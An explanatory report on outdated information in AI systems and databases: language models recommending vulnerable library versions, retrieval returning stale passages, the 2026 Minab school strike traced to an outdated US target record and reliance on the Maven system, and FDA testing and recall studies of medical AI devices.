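Programmers use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code released in numbered versions. When someone finds a security hole in a version, the hole is added to a public catalogue, and the library's makers usually fix it in a later release. A language model trained on older code may still recommend the vulnerable version.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 Python tasks from a programmers' question site. When told to write a version number next to each library, the models chose at least one version with a catalogued security vulnerability in 37% to 56% of tasks. Of those versions, 63% to 75% had vulnerabilities rated high or critical. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training cutoff.

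The models favoured popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. This lag is approximate because six of the ten models have no published cutoff, so Wang and colleagues used the dates those models gave. The models also tended to favour the same releases. For numpy, a library for numerical work, 43% of all recommendations were for a single version, so a flaw in that version can spread to many unrelated projects.

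Some of the exposure remains even with the newest library versions. When GPT-5.4 instead listed its libraries in a separate file, it gave a version for only 6% of them. Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release for the rest, and 28% of the tasks still contained a recorded security hole, compared with 46% when the model wrote version numbers into the code. The study covers only libraries with at least one recorded hole, so the rates would be lower for Python code in general.

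Outdated versions also break programs. A newer release may have removed a function that the code calls, or an old release may not install on a current computer. In a separate set of tasks with automatic tests, only 6% to 49% of the programs passed with the versions the models had chosen. Wang and colleagues traced the installation failures to the choice of version, not to faults in the code. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them suitable version numbers greatly reduced the number of security holes.

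### Retrieval and the age of the documents

Retrieval, which the section on safety filters introduced, gives a model new information without retraining it. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and builds an index of them. The index may record the words in each passage or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, a search program compares it with the index and ranks the passages by similarity.
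3. A second program may re-rank the best matches more carefully.
4. The system places the top few passages, often five or so, in front of the question and sends everything to the language model.
5. The model writes an answer based on the passages and on what it learned in training.

The system can now answer questions about events after the cutoff. But it can also receive an outdated passage, because steps 2 and 3 don't favour the newer of two similar passages unless the developers add a rule for dates.

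*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024. The search engine held both current and earlier versions of the articles. When it had no rule for dates, its top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

Three models then received selected passages. One passage contained the current answer, two were on a similar subject but did not contain it, and in some tests a fourth contained the outdated answer. The first number in each cell is the share of correct answers, and the second is the share of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model replied that it did not know.

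| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage | 93% / 4% | 89% / 5% | 77% / 4% |
| One outdated passage, most relevant first | 81% / 15% | 69% / 19% | 54% / 20% |
| The same, newest first | 88% / 9% | 69% / 24% | 41% / 36% |
| The same, oldest first | 74% / 20% | 64% / 23% | 62% / 13% |

Adding one outdated passage made wrong answers roughly three to five times as common when the most relevant passage came first, even though the correct answer was also provided. Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did best with the newest last, so a developer who switches models may also have to change the passage order.

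When the search returned only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it returned nothing useful. They usually repeated the outdated information, whereas without any relevant passage they often responded that they did not know. The models were small or mid-sized ones from 2024, and the outdated passages were nearly identical to the current ones, which makes the task harder than many real searches. Larger, newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

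### What the remedies cost

Putting a date on every passage takes little effort and helps a human reader who checks the sources, but it doesn't solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models the current date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the newest information, and the models still made the errors in the table. When asked directly, Llama 8B recognised outdated information as outdated only 58.5% of the time, and Qwen 41.3%.

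Filtering by date removes useful documents along with outdated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the ranking of older documents, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. A strict date limit would be risky in medicine, where a guideline from 2015 may still be in force and a web page from last month may repeat advice that experts have withdrawn. It is safer to remove documents that a newer version has replaced or a journal has retracted, but someone then has to track the status of every document.

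Giving a language model current documents can make its answers more up to date. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a small study of five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment from its 2015 guidelines. The researchers tested GPT-4 a few days after the new guidelines came out. Seven physicians judged that its recommendations agreed with the new guidelines 51% of the time without access to them and 91% of the time with access. However, the researchers chose the right document themselves, and a search engine can pick the wrong one.

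Updating the model itself takes more work and can damage what it already does well. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding models' real cutoffs, says major updates are rare partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared several updating methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They tested it on staging 1,992 cancer cases by current standards and on a general test of clinical conversations.

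| | Cancer staging | General clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Further training, best question format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Direct editing of stored facts, two methods | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

Further training worked best, but only with questions that made the model match several similar patients to a shared list of answers. The other three formats improved staging less, and two of them slightly lowered the general score. Editing particular facts inside the model lowered its general score by more than half. Everyone who wrote the study works for a company that develops medical AI. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

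The same study shows that a test can go out of date too. For one type of lung cancer, the best further training raised the model's accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4% on cases marked by current standards. On an older benchmark with a largely outdated answer key, its accuracy for the same cancer fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, so a developer who had only that benchmark would have rejected the update.

A model can also abstain, but then it withholds some correct answers. In the guideline test, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 37% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 never did. Of the recommendations GPT-4o gave, 83% were current, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. That is a small improvement for declining more than a third of the questions, though the models also differ in other ways. Abstaining works better if a model declines mainly when it would have been wrong, but models that have learned few reliable dates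 have little basis for deciding when to decline.

### Where web search still fails

Guan and colleagues also connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two sets of research tools that can search medical papers. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with ToolUniverse but fell to 76.6% with Biomni. (The 79.7% figure is higher than in the earlier table, apparently because it leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".) GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one percentage point either way. In one failure, the first search found the right guideline, but a second search, of the web, added conflicting documents, and the model chose the wrong answer. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* reports the same type of error in neurology, where systems merged older guidance with newer, correct guidelines.

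A model may also fail to search when it needs to. *LLMLagBench* points out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date. For example, a person who asks for the usual dose of a drug does not mention time, so the model may answer from memory.

Retractions remain difficult even for tools built for research. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each paper, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools designed for scientific work, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper, possibly because they search databases that their makers seldom synchronise with retraction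 records. Under the study's strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

The overviews are more worrying, because a user who asks about a topic has no particular paper to check. Depending on the tool, the overviews included between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. Newer versions may do better, but for now a researcher who uses an overview has to look up each paper on the journal's website or in a database of retractions.

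## The Minab school strike and an outdated target database

A military planner who picks targets from a database can act on outdated records, just as a chatbot can answer from outdated documents. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US target records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's military, although a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring base for roughly nine years.

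The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. By 22 November the US had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays a report in The Atlantic. Most public information about the mistake therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, particularly at CNN and Bloomberg News, whose articles also ran in other newspapers.

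### The strike and the death toll

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article with the most detailed account of the inquiry, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds. The physical evidence of American responsibility is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs the operations against Iran, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's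 *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In early April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a lower total of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks that total down into 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

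Press figures vary too. In March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 dead. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also from Bloomberg, estimated that nearly 200 people had died, 120 of them children. By September, Bloomberg was reporting more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Only the prosecutor's count has a full breakdown, which makes it easier to check than the others. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

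### How the entry became outdated

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | Satellite image |
| 2016–2017 | A barrier goes up between them, and the school gets its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources |
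| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, and the entry stays the same | Unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the yard | Satellite image |
| Before the war | Databases warn that information on Iranian targets needs updating, and commanders approve targets anyway | Unnamed sources |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Missile fragments |

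The changes at the site are the best-documented part of the story, since anyone can buy many of the images. Only small uncertainties remain, such as the exact timing. SAN reports that the barrier and the new entrance appear in images from 2016, while the Los Angeles Times dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017.

What happened inside the US government is less certain. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the analyst had entered the remark in 2019, but that it never reached military commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the apparent school and told one other person, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), the Times also reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had worked out the strike's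 coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

Shortly before the war, senior Pentagon officials pressed their subordinates to produce targets quickly, according to a CNN report of 7 July that 袁 (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Analysts began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and analysts had not updated the information on all of them when the strikes began, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, which draws on the same CNN story. Some of the information was more than ten years old.

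It makes sense to update mobile targets first, because a launcher can drive away within the hour. Buildings don't move, so an old record will usually still have the right coordinates. But a building's use can change, and the coordinates in the Minab entry were no help in detecting that.

Three people told CNN that the databases had displayed warnings about outdated records and that senior commanders had approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account. If it is correct, the software had detected that the information was old, and the failure was the decision by commanders who could have waited for an update to go ahead without one.

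### The target database and its delayed replacement

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) is the authoritative source for US targeting. The military created it in the 1980s, and it often depends on people entering updates by hand. It covers installations, facilities, military forces and concentrations of people around the world. It is also the national database for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places that American forces should not attack.

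Keeping both kinds of list in one database can weaken the no-strike list's protection, because one outdated entry can make both lists wrong. If a building's only entry describes it as a naval facility, a planner who searches the no-strike list will not find a school there.

In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs", the Los Angeles Times reported in June. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revised doctrine is not public, but a copy reviewed by Bloomberg still names MIDB as the authoritative source. It also states that no single system connects all the places where targeting work happens. At least two tools that analysts use to annotate satellite images have historically not been connected to the target database, according to people familiar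 with them.

Old entries were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there. They collected new satellite images and other intelligence, but the most important updates still took more than a year. Even if only a small share of entries becomes wrong each year, many will be wrong after a decade or two without updates.

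The planned replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, and the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. Finishing the move on time probably would not have been enough to prevent the strike. According to SAN, the old intelligence on Iranian targets came from MARS as well as MIDB. A new database containing the old records would have had the same wrong entry for Minab unless someone had rechecked the site or connected the tool that held the analyst's remark.

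Staffing was also a problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI programme, told Bloomberg that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

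### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that brings more than 150 data inputs together in one program. Officers use it to plan strikes and to follow operations as they happen. Public accounts suggest that a fixed target such as the one in Minab passes through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts study a site and record its location and purpose in the target database.
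2. Maven takes in the record along with satellite images, radar readings and other intelligence.
3. The software suggests targets and helps staff to rank them and to match them with weapons and fuel.
4. Imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers review the proposed targets.
5. A commander decides whether to strike, and a launch crew carries out the order.

Maven received the Minab site with its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day, according to people involved in the inquiry. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

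The time savings may have made staff less likely to notice outdated entries. Someone who spends hours on a list has some chance of noticing that an entry is very old or that an image shows a playground, even if nobody has asked them to check. Faster software removes that chance unless staff use the time saved to check deliberately. This is only an inference, since the public accounts don't establish how many outdated entries staff used to catch this way.

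Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), language models in Maven scan and summarise documents and are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Both descriptions could be true if "suggested" means that Claude helped sort or rank sites already on a list. Neither article describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

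### The dispute over the cause

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human-led systems.

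Later reporting supports part of this account, since staff did fail to update the database. But at least one analyst had evidently recognised the changes, so failure to notice them was not the main problem. The claim that AI would probably have avoided the error also depends on someone having set it to look for outdated entries. Its capacity to read a great deal of information would not help without that instruction.

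The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg had worked on it directly. In the September Los Angeles Times article, they blamed a series of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, though it is unclear why.

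Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

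These positions conflict less than they seem to. Overreliance on AI is a human error, and it can happen when the software works as designed. Suppose a list has 50 outdated entries. Careful staff catch 80% of them and miss 10. If the staff believe that the software checks for old records, they may look less carefully and catch only 40%, missing 30 even though the software made no mistake.

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. If the targeting systems displayed warnings about old records, as CNN's sources say, it is odd that Central Command staff were relying on Maven to find such records and did not learn of the problem. Maven may not have displayed the databases' warnings, or commanders may have seen them when the staff who prepared the list did not. The full inquiry report could settle this by describing what Maven displayed for the Minab entry and who saw it.

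Everyone in this dispute also has an interest to protect. Officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir sells the software and now employs several former senior military officials. The anonymous accounts agree on the outdated entry and the unlinked remark, so those two points are fairly secure even without the report. The evidence of overreliance on Maven is weaker because it comes from one group of officials speaking to one news organisation.

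Cuts to civilian protection may have removed another chance to catch the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether the team would have questioned the site.

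The Pentagon's handling of the inquiry has made these questions harder to answer. Within a week of the strike, two stages of damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to CNN. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Investigators submitted their findings in April, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though the information could help commanders who were still launching strikes. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times. A Pentagon official said the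 investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

### Why a more accurate image classifier need not have helped

The description of the Minab school as a naval facility came from a record that people had made years earlier. Public accounts do not describe an image classifier making that error in 2026. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a site like this one would have been on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Even a perfectly accurate classifier cannot correct an error about a target if nobody runs it on that target.

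In 2019, the analyst looked at the images and noticed the right thing, but the observation went into a tool with no connection to the target database. Even a perfect classifier would not have changed the entry if it had sent its results to the same tool.

A classifier given an image from 2013 can at best describe the site as it was that year, when the school and the base shared a compound. The images in use before the strike were apparently newer. If they were seven years old, as the New York Times reported, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrance and probably the play markings were already there. Image analysis could have caught the error even with those images if someone had run it on every fixed target and sent the results to the people who maintained the list.

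### Checks that could have caught the entry

The simplest check compares today's date with the date when someone last verified the record. It needs no AI, and the reported database warnings seem to have worked in much this way. But staff can easily ignore a warning when a large share of the records carry one. They could make the warnings more useful by sorting the old records by the number of civilians nearby. An old entry for a building in a town would then come before one for a radar station in the desert, even if the radar was the greater military threat.

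Change detection software lines up two images of the same place, compares them pixel by pixel, and marks the areas that differ by more than a set amount. A person then has to decide whether a marked area is a new wall or only a shadow. According to Albergotti, reviewers commonly looked over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and sent anything odd for this kind of comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. This practice was weak because reviewers had to suspect a change before they could order a comparison, and the outdated record gave them little reason to.

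Running the comparison automatically on every target would fix that, but only if the older image is the one analysts used to classify the site, or one from the same time. If the software had compared images from 2019 and 2026, it would have detected no change in the wall or the separate entrance, because both would have been in each image.

Public sources provide a check independent of military records. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and an internet search would have found it too. Some targeting experts hope to compare target lists automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person for review.

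Such a check would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are now civilian sites, and the check finds 8 of them but also flags 5% of the others. Staff would get about 58 flags, of which 8, or about one in seven, are right. They would have to review those 58 sites only once, before a planned attack, and could prevent eight strikes on civilian buildings. The same rate would wear out nurses if it came from a sepsis alarm that sounds all day. Since an enemy could label a barracks as a school on a public map, a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal of the target.

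All of these checks produce warnings, and people reportedly set warnings aside before the strike on Minab. Under a stricter rule requiring re-verification, the software could block an expired record from being added to a strike list until a named person had confirmed the site's current use from a recent image. US doctrine already includes target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is, but the commander can choose whether to use it. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether this included vetting.

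The laws of war also require an attacker to verify targets. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had not taken every feasible step to confirm the site's military use, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had accomplished nothing for human rights.

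Under a strict duty to re-check targets, forces could still attack the sites that staff have verified and leave fixed sites with expired records for a later day. That would reduce the delay, which is the main argument against the duty. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the North Korean update shows that re-checking thousands of sites can take more than a year. Waiting is a military disadvantage because the enemy may empty a naval base after the first strikes, but the disadvantage would be small for the low-priority sites that, according to CNN's sources, analysts had not had time to update.

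### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. No official document confirms the details, and nobody has published the number of anomalies caught or the share of outdated entries that Maven still misses.

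Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, staff can take the school off that day's list, but the entry stays wrong until someone edits it. Other commands or programs that use the database would receive the same error. A link that let an analyst's remark in any tool put a hold on the matching database entry would address more directly what reportedly went wrong in 2019. The public descriptions of the changes do not mention one.

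The new functions could also encourage the kind of reliance that the inquiry reportedly found. In the earlier example, careful staff working without software missed 10 of 50 outdated entries. Suppose Maven now catches half of the 50, and staff who trust it catch only 40% of the remaining 25. They would miss 15, five more than the careful staff missed without software. If staff kept catching 40% of what Maven left, Maven would have to catch two-thirds of the outdated entries just to match the careful staff, and more if the software and the staff tend to miss the same ones. Central Command could measure this by planting entries it knows to be outdated in a practice list, then counting how many the software catches and how many the staff catch with and without it.

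## Testing whether a medical AI device is fit for its purpose

Unlike the planners in the Minab case, who were working against a deadline, makers of medical AI usually have time to test a product before anyone relies on it. In the United States, many of them need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell it. The FDA regulates these products as medical devices even when they consist only of software. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology.

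### How the intended use determines the test

A device is fit for its purpose if there is evidence that it performs well enough for a stated use, in the conditions of that use. The National Academies treat this separately from whether the developers built the system to its specification. A sepsis model can calculate every score as specified and still alert doctors too late to help.

An application to the FDA has to state the device's intended use, including its purpose and which patients it is for. Suppose a company has trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and is considering two uses for it.

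| Intended use | Effect of a missed case | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Move suspected pneumonia to the top of the radiologist's list | The radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later | A healthy patient's X-ray jumps the queue |
| Report normal X-rays without a radiologist | The patient may go home untreated | A radiologist reads the X-ray, as before |

A model that misses 10% of cases might be useful for sorting a radiologist's worklist but dangerous as a replacement for the radiologist. Evidence that it works for sorting therefore does not show that it can safely replace the radiologist, even though the software is identical.

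The intended use also determines whose X-rays belong in the test. A device for adults and children needs to be tested on both. In its report on an April 2026 talk by Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, MedTech Dive writes that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflects the intended population.

Devices built on generative AI are harder to test this way because users can type almost anything into them. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rate their risk on two scales, one for how much the device does by itself and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA is also considering tests modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first face a broad examination of its clinical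 knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then have to show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to these proposals.

### What clearance requires

Most medical AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker can use the De Novo pathway and show that the device is safe and effective without relying on one. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

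A 510(k) application does not have to include a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. The maker can often use a retrospective test on stored images or records, and some devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device. If each new device in such a chain were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still counted as equivalent, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80% over five generations, although no single comparison would show a large drop.

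The pathway has a practical justification, since a prospective study can take years and a slightly improved version of a well-understood product may not need one. The argument is weaker for a learned model because two products with the same intended use and similar test scores may rely on different features of the image.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker that retrains a cleared model may need a new application, which gives it a reason to leave an ageing model alone. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then update the device without a new application for each change that the plan covers. For the X-ray model, this could work as follows:

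1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from two new types of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol that sets out where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and describes how it will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
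5. After clearance, the company retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it.

If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as extending the device from adults to children, can require a new application. The FDA's guidance covers all three pathways and includes a flowchart for deciding when a new application is necessary.

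King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance to 4 December 2024, while Brown and Szewczyk describe final guidance issued in August 2025, so the later document seems to be a reissue. The FDA also planned separate guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

A test becomes less reliable when a company uses it repeatedly on new versions of a device. Suppose a version that is too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance would be lower if the versions were tested on the same images, because the results would not be fully independent, but the company's plan should still limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

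### Guidance on the rest of a device's life

In January 2025, the FDA published 67 pages of draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to everyday use. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the draft covers user interfaces, risks and data, and gives examples of the documents that makers should submit.

The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. It had moved up from the B-list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit. Even final guidance only describes what the FDA recommends, so a maker can propose another way to meet the law.

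The FDA has made less progress on measuring how devices perform after sale. On 30 September 2025, it asked for practical methods to do this, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, identifies the main concern as whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their lives. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, which closed on 1 December 2025, was for discussion only and proposed no change in policy. The August 2026 discussion paper again included questions about monitoring after sale, this time for generative AI.

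### Recalls and missing clinical validation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for a connection between weak evidence before clearance and recalls afterwards. In November 2024 they searched the FDA's recall database for 950 cleared AI devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Each event is one recall number paired with one device, so a single fault could produce several events. A recall may require only a software correction.

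Of the 182 events, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 44 involved delays or loss of function. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported no clinical validation, a retrospective test or a prospective one. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation are recalled, this ratio implies a recall rate of about 8% for those without it.

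This doesn't prove that the missing validation led to the recalls. A maker may have tested its device without publishing the results, and makers that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies as for private ones, which suggests that differences between companies matter a lot. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department, which oversees the FDA, said it could not confirm the study's numbers.

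Hardware could be another explanation. Some AI devices are programs, and others are whole machines that can overheat or break. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and their count includes 14 recall events for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did adjust for it in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a follow-up covering 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them.

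| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Before any adjustment, the odds of a recall were 3.2 times as high for devices without a study as for devices with one, close to the earlier result. The two analyses cover many of the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

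The difference shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model estimates a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if the device has a clinical study and 4.9% if it doesn't. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2–12.7% and 1.6–16.8%, overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they used a loose standard, accepting any association with at least an 80% probability of being real.

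Their adjustment for safety problems reported by users and makers may also have removed part of a real effect. If poor testing leads to faults, faults lead to reports, and reports lead to recalls, comparing only devices with similar reports hides some of the harm done by poor testing. The association is therefore plausible, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of how many recalls better validation would prevent.

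Recalls are also a rough measure of whether a device works, since somebody has to notice a fault first. A program that misses one tumour in five may never be recalled if nobody compares its results with later diagnoses, and a maker that monitors its device closely may find more reasons to recall it. How people use a device matters too. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems in the study by Ren and colleagues. A test on stored images alone would not reveal such problems, because no nurse or doctor takes part.

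### Models with equal scores that behave differently

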